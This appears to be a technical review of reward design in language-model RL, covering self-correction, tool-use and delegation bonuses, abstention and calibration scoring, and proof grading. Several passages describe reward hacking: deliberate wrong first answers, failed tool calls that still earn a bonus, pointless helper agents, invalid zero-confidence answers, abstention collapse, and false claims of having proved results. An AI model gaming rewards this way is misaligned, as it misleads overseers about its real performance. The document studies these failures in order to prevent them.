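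Telling the model that it is wrong removes much of the difficulty. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when a model trained with RL on single attempts failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. They then trained it with a request to try again that appeared only after a wrong answer, which raised accuracy over several attempts by up to 14%. In this setting, the model gets no reward for repeating a rejected answer and cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. But it also doesn't have to detect its own mistakes, which is the harder part of SCoRe's task.

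Two-stage training remains in use. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies it to a model that looks at a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. In the first stage, the model makes several revisions of the same first attempt, so any difference in reward comes from the revision. The second stage trains both attempts together.

### SCoRe against an opponent

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (November 2026), Abbasloo and Cheng repeated SCoRe training on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, again with α = 10 and separate credit for each answer. Averaged over nine benchmarks, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma.

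They then tested whether the models could defend a right answer and give up a wrong one when another model argued against them. The test has 327 questions, and each answer faces 17 challengers. In their own method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer. The table shows how often each model ended with the right answer:

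| Model | Its answer was right, the challenge wrong | Its answer was wrong, the challenge right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base model | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 49.1% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, base model | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 28.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 89.5% | 55.4% |

After SCoRe, the models still gave in to most challenges, whether the challenges were right or wrong. This suggests that learning to revise after a general instruction carries over poorly to judging a specific objection. It does not contradict the 2024 results, because SCoRe trains a model to reread its own work and never presents it with an opposing argument.

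Self-Disagreement gives a reward of 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for correctly judging the opposing answer. It subtracts 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for failing to accept a right correction. The opposing argument receives no reward, and training does not reinforce it. The reward for the final answer doubles if both earlier answers were wrong, so a model that makes a deliberate mistake can receive at most 2.4, the same maximum as for being right both times. Abbasloo and Cheng had seen models give wrong first answers on purpose so they could correct them. They checked for this and found that first-answer accuracy rose in the final runs.

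The trained models also became more stubborn (last column). In Qwen's test, wrong challenges to right answers were more than twice as common as right challenges to wrong answers, so stubbornness alone would have raised its score. To separate stubbornness from better judgement, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and the same challenges. The average of the two rates was 5.1 points higher than the base model's for Qwen and 17.2 points higher for Gemma. Both had therefore become better at telling right challenges from wrong ones, though Qwen's improvement was modest.

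## Image tools, helper agents and web search: skills the model can avoid using

A model can ignore a new tool if it earns as much reward without it, just as it can avoid correcting its first answer by copying it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Pixel Reasoner* when they gave two new operations to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. One zooms in on part of an image, and the other selects up to 8 of a video's 16 frames for a closer look.

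At first the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, used the operations in 20% of its attempts. About 41% of those attempts ran into an error, 36% ended in a wrong answer, and 23% succeeded, compared with a 49.5% success rate for attempts without the operations. If the questions were equally hard in both cases, the reward gap is about −0.26, and RL will train the model to use the operations less often.

Su and colleagues therefore began with SFT on 7,500 examples, of which 5,500 used the operations. Some of these examples included a look in the wrong place, followed by a correction. After SFT, the model used the operations in about 55% of its attempts. But when ordinary RL rewarded only right answers, that share fell to zero within 240 updates. The model was still better at reasoning in text alone, and many of the training questions didn't need a closer look.

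### A bonus for under-used operations

To keep the model practising, Su and colleagues added a bonus for attempts that use an operation:

bonus = 0.5 × max(0.3 − u, 0)

Here u is the share of attempts at the same question that use an image operation. If one of eight attempts uses one, it earns a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or 0.0875. If two do, each earns 0.025, and if three or more do, the bonus is zero. Each operation after the first lowers an attempt's reward by 0.05, which discourages repeated zooming.

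A bonus of 0.0875 can have a large effect, even though a right answer earns a reward of 1. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right and only one of them used zoom. That answer earns 1.0875 and the others earn 1. Under the standard GRPO formula, its advantage is +2.65, as large as if it had been the only right answer. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the bonus has little effect. The bonus therefore matters most when zooming makes no difference to the result. This includes groups in which every answer is wrong, so the bonus can also reinforce zooming that doesn't help.

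With the bonus, use of the operations fell for about 50 updates, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80%. The bonus can't explain a rise that large, because it disappears once three attempts in eight use an operation. By then the operations were probably leading to more right answers.

The ablations, runs that leave out one part of the method, had these scores on four tests. V* covers small details in large photographs, TallyQA covers counting, MVBench covers videos and InfographicVQA covers infographics.

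| Training | V* | TallyQA | MVBench | InfographicVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.4 | 68.6 | 63.8 | 80.7 | 70.9 |
| SFT only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RL without the bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| RL without SFT first | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
| SFT without corrected mistakes, then RL | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
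| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

Leaving out the bonus lowered the score by 2.5 points on average. On V*, the drop was 3.2 points, or about six of the 191 questions. The model trained without the bonus had stopped using the operations but still scored 4.1 points higher than the original on average, so most of the full method's 6.6-point gain didn't depend on them.

The worst RL run used the bonus but had no corrected mistakes in its SFT examples. This model tried and failed at the operations more and more often. It would request some frames, get an error message, ignore it and answer from what it had already seen. It earned the bonus for trying the operation and the full reward for the answer.

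### Does the model use what it sees?

Even an operation that works may not affect the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested this by secretly replacing each close-up with a random part of the same image. These are the accuracies for Pixel Reasoner and DeepEyes, another model that can zoom:

| Model and test | No zoom | Zoom | Zoom returns a random part |
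|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Reasoner, V* | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner, HR-Bench-4K | 74.4% | 74.0% | 70.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner, MME-RealWorld-Lite | 54.4% | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepEyes, V* | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |

DeepEyes zoomed in on about four in five of the V* questions, but it did just as well with random close-ups or no zoom. Pixel Reasoner did use its close-ups, which helped a lot on MME-RealWorld-Lite. It did worse with random close-ups, but part of that drop may have come from being misled by them rather than from losing useful information.

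Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome rewards cause this empty zooming, because a right answer gets the same reward whether or not the model used the close-up. They present this as a hypothesis, since testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward. A bonus for zooming doesn't depend on whether the model used the close-up either, and it also rewards the empty zooms.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the improvement during RL depends on the tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B to use a zoom tool, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them with and without the tool every 80 updates. By their measure, over 70% of the improvement also appeared without the tool. In using the tool, the models mostly learned to avoid spoiling answers they could already get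 right. They improved little at using it on questions they couldn't otherwise answer.

### A lead agent that does all the work itself

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, met a similar problem when it trained a model to delegate. In Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a lead agent can start helper agents, give each a part of the task and combine their results. RL trains only the lead agent. The helpers are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each helper did its part.

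The lead agent tended to do everything itself, one step after another, which Kimi Team call serial collapse. Delegating badly earns less than working alone, so a lead agent that hasn't yet learned to delegate has little reason to practise. Their reward adds two terms to the one for the result:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting helpers) + λ₂ × (share of helpers' tasks finished) + reward for the result

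Without the second term, a reward for starting helpers would be easy to game. Suppose the lead agent earns 1 for success and 0.02 for each helper it starts. If it divides a task sensibly among three helpers and succeeds 70% of the time, it earns 0.76 on average. If it starts 20 helpers with nothing useful to do, then works alone and succeeds 60% of the time, it earns 1.00 on average, so RL would favour starting the pointless helpers.

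The second term makes this harder, because helpers with vague or impossible tasks won't finish them. But the lead agent could still hand out trivial tasks that every helper finishes. Kimi Team therefore reduce both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training. In the example, the reward then depends only on the success rates of 70% and 60%, so sensible delegation earns more.

Pixel Reasoner's bonus also disappears, but it depends on how often the model currently uses the operations, so it returns if the model starts to neglect them. Kimi's reward weights shrink to zero regardless of how much the lead agent delegates. If the agent still delegates badly by then, nothing in the reward stops it from going back to working alone.

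Kimi Team also changed the problems. They wrote tasks that need a search through many independent sources or several separate lines of reasoning, and that a single agent could hardly finish within the limit on steps. The instructions don't mention working in parallel. To make the limit favour delegation, they count critical steps, which approximate the time that passes instead of the total work:

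critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + slowest helper's steps)

Suppose a task has three parts that take 10, 12 and 30 steps. An agent working alone needs 52. If the lead agent spends one step starting three helpers, only the longest helper's steps are added, so the count is 1 + 30 = 31. Under a limit of 40, the agent can succeed only by delegating, so rewarding the result is enough to favour delegation. Splitting the longest part in half reduces the count to 16. Ten more helpers that each waste five steps would leave it at 16, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises useless helpers.

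During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the finished model scored 78.4% with helpers and 60.6% alone. Much of that lead may come from more room for notes, since a single agent that cleared old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9%. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, helpers raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and cut the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

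These figures compare two ways of running the same model, so they don't show which part of the training mattered. The helpers also add work, since each could take up to 100 steps on BrowseComp, according to the announcement on Moonshot's Kimi website. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that Moonshot has published too little about the data, the optimiser and the ablations for others to reproduce the method.

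Running more helper agents at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as lead agents, found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most helpers running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### Which parts of a search agent improve

When a reward covers only the final answer, it is hard to tell which of the steps leading to it have improved. In *CO-GRAFT*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) measured which steps improved in agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The agent earns a reward for matching the known answer exactly and a small bonus for correct formatting. It has four jobs: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing search queries, and writing the final answer.

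The researchers had the trained model and its untrained version write each attempt together, assigning each of the four jobs to one model or the other. They tested all 2⁴ = 16 combinations on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and 1,000 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages.

Here are four of the 16 results on NQ for Qwen2.5-3B, with the untrained model doing all the other work:

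| Jobs done by the trained model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Queries | 18.3% |
| Reasoning | 34.6% |
| Reasoning and queries | 36.0% |

The queries' share of the 20.2-point gain in the last row depends on the order in which the trained model takes over the two jobs. The queries add 2.5 points if it takes them over first, and 1.4 if it takes over the reasoning first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each job's contribution over all possible orders. This gives 1.95 points to queries and 18.25 to reasoning.

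Four jobs can be ordered in 24 ways. The full calculation divides the total gain of 29.4 points into 20.6 for reasoning, 5.0 for writing the answer, 1.9 for deciding when to search and 1.8 for queries. Queries account for about 6% of the gain. Chandradevan and colleagues report that the query share never exceeds 15% in any of their models, although their tables include three values of 16%.

Queries may still matter to overall performance, because the method divides up only the improvement from RL. The untrained model's queries may already have been good enough, leaving RL little to improve. Or better queries might have helped a lot, but the reward for the final answer didn't teach them. When the researchers gave the untrained model the passages that the trained one had found, its score rose by at most 3 points, so the trained model's searches were not much more useful. The test didn't measure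 how much ideal passages would have added. Some search skill may also count as reasoning, since the agent often plans a search before writing the query.

The agents hadn't learned to judge when they had found enough, either. When the researchers replaced the decision to search with a fixed number of searches, the best number scored within one point of the trained agent. For one model, this was one search per question on NQ and two on HotpotQA. The researchers chose the best number using the test questions, which slightly favours the fixed rule.

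Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct made 1.4 searches per NQ question before RL and none afterwards, and its accuracy rose only from 29.0% to 32.2%. The version without instruction training kept searching, and its accuracy rose from 12.6% to 44.2%, finishing 12 points higher. The instruction-trained model may have had less to gain from searching at first, because it could already answer many questions.

### Paying for use or choosing problems that need it

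Both Pixel Reasoner and Kimi K2.5 reward the model for using an operation. This bonus is easy to add, and it encourages practice before the operation improves the model's answers. It can also counteract a badly designed reward. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a reward for sensible tool use that gave full marks to attempts with no tool calls, so the model stopped calling tools. Adding a bonus for making at least one call and giving a score of zero for making none fixed this.

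Giving the bonus only when the final answer is right doesn't ensure that the operation helped. Suppose the reward for a right answer is 1 without zooming and 1.1 with it. If a model gets an easy question right 95% of the time without zooming, it will get more reward on average by zooming as long as its accuracy stays above about 86% (0.95 ÷ 1.1). So the bonus can make the model zoom even when this lowers its accuracy by 8 points. If the model gets a question right only 10% of the time, the bonus can outweigh a loss of less than one point. The distortion is therefore largest on easy questions, where zooming is least useful. SCoRe's bonus for correction, in contrast, gives no reward just for making a change.

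Ma and colleagues tried adding a bonus of 0.1 to the reward for right answers that involved a tool call. Qwen2.5-VL then zoomed much more often, both on questions it could already answer and on those it couldn't. It corrected more wrong answers but also changed more right ones to wrong, and it became only slightly better at using the tool on hard questions. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to zoom before this training. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) also gives a bonus for optional tools only when the answer is right, but reports that models still found ways to game its rewards.

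The alternative is to choose problems that the model can't solve without the skill, so that the reward for a right answer favours using it. Kimi Team did this with delegation. When an earlier version of the model sometimes ignored images, they did the same, training it on tasks that require looking at the image, including science and mathematics problems filtered for this purpose.

The choice of problems may also explain why Ma and colleagues' Qwen2.5-VL kept zooming usefully without a bonus, while Su and colleagues' model stopped. Ma and colleagues drew about 80% of their training data from collections built mainly around high-resolution images, to encourage use of the tool. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), use of image tools also collapsed when the reward covered only accuracy and format.

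A model still can't learn an operation from problems that need it if it almost never succeeds with that operation. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL failed both before and after training, with or without the tool. They judged that the model should have zoomed in 82 of 100 cases where it hadn't. In the 99 cases where it had zoomed, it chose the wrong part of the image 52 times, and it found the right part but answered wrongly 37 times. Zooming more often would not fix those 89 failures. The model would first need to get better at choosing where to look and at reading what it finds, which Su and colleagues' SFT examples were meant to teach.

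As a model learns to answer more questions from the whole image, fewer problems require it to zoom, so developers would have to keep replacing the ones that no longer do. Ma and colleagues suggest rewarding the model when using the tool lets it answer a question it would otherwise get wrong, and penalising it when using the tool makes it miss a question it would otherwise get right. This would reward the tool's benefit instead of its use, but the model would have to attempt each question both with and without the tool.

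## Saying "I don't know": what right-or-wrong scoring teaches about uncertainty

Right-or-wrong scoring gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The average reward for guessing equals the chance of being right, so guessing earns more than abstaining whenever that chance is above zero, and the same when it is zero.

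Right-or-wrong scoring discourages saying "I don't know", whereas using image tools or helper agents only earned too little extra reward at first. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" in seven of eight attempts and makes one lucky guess. GRPO then reinforces the guess and makes "I don't know" less likely, just as if those seven answers had been confident mistakes.

### The exam argument

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer gets no points. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

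Kalai and colleagues argue that some false answers originate in pretraining. A model can't work out a person's birthday from a pattern, so it has to have seen it, and many birthdays appear only once in the training text. They prove that, in a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays appear once, a base model whose probabilities match the data will give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

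Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but developers compare models by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks use right-or-wrong scoring. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer with factual errors.

They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

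p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and no penalty for errors produces the same threshold.

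### Scoring a stated confidence

A confidence threshold only separates answers above it from those below. A model could instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Training it to state this probability honestly requires a reward based on a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score when the model reports its true probability.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

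p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p. A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 50% and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and the outcome instead of its square, the same model would have an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would score better by exaggerating its confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recently published confidence rewards are not proper, including one based on an absolute difference.

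The Brier score has a loophole of its own when it is the whole reward. A model that gives an answer it is sure is wrong, with a confidence of 0, has no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a reward for being right:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model still does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberate mistake earns 0, less than a weak guess earns on average. This reward still never favours silence, but a user or a program can discard answers whose reported confidence is lower than the situation requires.

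Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. If a model reports confidence q, the logarithmic score penalises a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q). A model that is 20% likely to be right and reports this honestly then earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 on average. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, the model gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score did not have this effect, probably because the model was rarely so unsure. But using the Brier score without a reward for correctness on those questions reduced accuracy to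 zero.

### Accuracy and calibration after training

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a variant of GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed to be sure of the answer. The model trained with the combined reward wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score.

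They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
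| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary RL, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward made the model's confidence far more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems had a similar effect. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with the combined reward and 0.26 with ordinary RL, and accuracy was about 73% in both cases. On other subjects, calibration error was 0.25 with the combined reward and 0.49 with ordinary RL, but accuracy was slightly lower with the combined reward (50.9% against 52.5%).

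An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The benefit also varied between models. On HotpotQA, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.38 under ordinary RL to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

Changing the reward improved calibration much more than asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with ordinary RL to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

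### Can RL erode a skill the base model had?

Ordinary RL made the model more accurate on HotpotQA without teaching it when it was likely to be wrong. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but the trained model claimed nearly 100% confidence almost every time, so the remaining error is the gap between 100% and its accuracy of 63%. On the other question sets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

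The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers can be better calibrated than its stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before RL, but matched much less well afterward.

Right-or-wrong scoring can directly make a model overconfident. Suppose that, on a large set of questions, a base model gives option A a probability of 60% and option B 40%, and each option is right exactly that often. Choosing A earns 0.6 on average and choosing B earns 0.4, so RL pushes the model towards always choosing A. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 60%, but it now gives A a probability of 100%. Fan's objective and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) both counter this narrowing with a proper scoring rule.

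An outcome reward can therefore damage a skill the model learned in pretraining, as well as fail to build a new one. GPT-4 is only indirect evidence that outcome rewards cause such damage, because its RL relied heavily on human ratings. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the base model had little skill to lose, because its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

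After ordinary RL, the model still had some information about its own reliability that it was not rewarded for reporting. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers were nearly all too high, but on HotpotQA they ranked right answers above wrong ones 72% of the time, slightly more often than the confidence taught by the combined reward (69%).

### Models that stop answering

A reward for abstaining can make a model abstain on everything. Suppose a quarter of the training problems are easy and the model solves them 90% of the time, while it solves the rest 10% of the time. If "I don't know" earns 0.4, the best policy is to answer the easy problems and abstain on the rest, for an average reward of 0.525. But a model that can't yet tell them apart averages 0.30 by always answering and 0.40 by always abstaining, so RL may push it to abstain everywhere before it learns the difference.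 Learning then stops, because every attempt in a group gets the same reward and so has zero advantage.

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network playing a maze game could either look for the exit or walk to a safe square nearby. When the reward for the safe square was 0.4, networks trained with GRPO and with RLOO both soon went there every time. In further runs with RLOO, the same happened at any reward of 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the network almost never used the safe square. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse in language models trained on short factual questions with rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

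Penalties for errors carry the same risk. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that within ten updates stopped answering questions it could demonstrably still solve. The training curve appears to show improvement during such a collapse, because abstaining scores 0, while the earlier mistakes scored below 0, so the average reward rises.

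Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the base model, but Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't prevent this. The penalty's effect on the choice between answering and abstaining contains the same factor p(1 − p) as the reward's effect in the idealised model, so both fade as abstention approaches 100%.

They also show that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If seven of eight attempts abstain and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. When answers are this rare, GRPO therefore favours answering at any confidence above 50%, even if the penalty was meant to set the threshold at 75% or 90%.

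There are two competing remedies. Che and colleagues recommend not letting the model abstain during training. The model always answers and states a confidence, which is trained with a proper scoring rule. The confidence threshold for abstaining applies only when someone uses the model. Damani and colleagues take essentially the same approach.

Arora and colleagues keep the choice but change what training maximises, to

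(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

where c is the value of abstaining. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rarer, so the model can't afford to give up entirely. In the simplest case, where each answer to a problem succeeds with probability s, the best policy is to answer always if s is at least c, and otherwise in a share (1 − c)/(1 − s) of attempts. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.1, the model would still answer 22% of the time, which gives it a chance to improve.

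On AIME problems, the most cautious setting, c = 0.8, reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. Under the simple reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0.8 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, these results would score at most 0.76, while a model that always abstained would score 0.80. Maximising the simple reward could therefore have produced a much less useful model. In tests on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues also found that their method gave more right answers for the same number of errors than the combined reward with a threshold did.

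### Thresholds and benchmarks in practice

How cautious a model should be depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the capacity of a lift. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best for every use unless the question states the confidence threshold for answering. But in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, they accept that real users rarely state one. Arora and colleagues partly avoid the problem by training one model to follow five levels of caution described in ordinary words, from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses. It also helps if the model states its confidence, because the user can then choose the threshold after seeing the answer.

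Benchmarks that reward guessing are a harder problem to solve, because a developer who trains a model to abstain may see its score fall. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% right against 20.2%.

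The *Nature* paper therefore proposes stating the scoring rule in every benchmark question. To test the effect, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. When the stated rule deducted one point for each error, the check raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models also did worse with the check under ordinary scoring and better with it under the stated rule. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

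Methods for training models to abstain or state their confidence are now easy to find. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, presents the reward of Damani and colleagues as a direct replacement for right-or-wrong scoring. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends that reward to cover confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that developers can adjust the balance between accuracy and false answers by changing the reward for abstaining.

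It is harder to tell how widely commercial developers use such rewards. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) mentions one commercial model, Jev. TypeSafe, which makes it, describes its training as RL for calibrated decisions but has not published the details. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, so at least one large developer has released a model that often abstains, even though abstaining lowers its score on an accuracy benchmark.

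## Right answers without sound reasoning: proofs and explanations

Checking only the final answer can hide gaps in an argument as well as a model's uncertainty. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for every positive integer k such that

[C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive integer n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n. For n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2^k + 1)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. A model that tries a few more small cases will see that even values keep working, and can guess the right answer, "all even k". The hard part is proving that they work for every n, and a reward for the final answer gives no credit for that.

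A full proof and the guess both earn 1, so proving the result adds almost nothing to the reward. Wen and colleagues' argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning doesn't apply here, because it depends on sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than guessing does.

Many theorems have no final answer that an automatic check could score. Problem 1 of the same contest, for example, asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough.

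### Olympiad proofs in early 2025

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts grade USAMO proofs by reasoning models that did very well in contests that check only the final answer. They began testing within hours of the problems' release, so the first models couldn't have seen the problems in training, and they added newer models later. Each of the 11 models tried all six problems four times. Two experts graded the attempts at each problem, giving up to 7 points per solution, with partial credit for real progress.

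| Model | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| The other seven models | 0.9 to 2.0 |

The top four models got most of their points on the two easiest problems. On problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. The model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame RL that rewards a single answer in a marked box, which seems to have taught models to give one even when the problem doesn't call for it.

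The graders classified the first serious error in each failed solution as faulty logic, an unproven assumption, a wrong overall approach ("creativity") or a calculation mistake. Faulty logic was the most common, and models often called a crucial step trivial instead of proving it. They also assumed that patterns in small cases held in general, which is often enough when only the answer counts. Most of the models calculated well.

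Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. The exceptions were two attempts by o3 at problem 2.

These scores alone don't show that answer rewards caused the weakness, because USAMO problems are also harder than those in most answer-only contests. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 55.8% on olympiad-level problems with checkable answers but only 20.4% on olympiad-level proofs. SFT on 7,500 proofs by a stronger model raised the proof score to 39.5% but the answer score only to 57.5%. The problems in the two tests differ, but much of the original weakness must have been in writing proofs rather than finding answers.

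One remedy is to reward proofs that another model judges to be correct, but the models available in early 2025 were poor judges. When Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini the grading scheme and a correct solution, it scored its own proofs at 19.5 points out of 42, while human graders had scored them at 0.9. RL with such a judge would reward a model for presenting unsound proofs as correct.

Models have improved greatly since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same group, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. But in May 2026, when leading models were given false statements made by altering research results, they still frequently claimed to have proved them.

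### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained their own model to judge proofs. (They work at DeepSeek and are not the group that tested random rewards.) Given a problem and a proof, this verifier lists any faults and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

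They collected 17,503 proof problems from contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. They then used GRPO to train the verifier with the reward

1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing.

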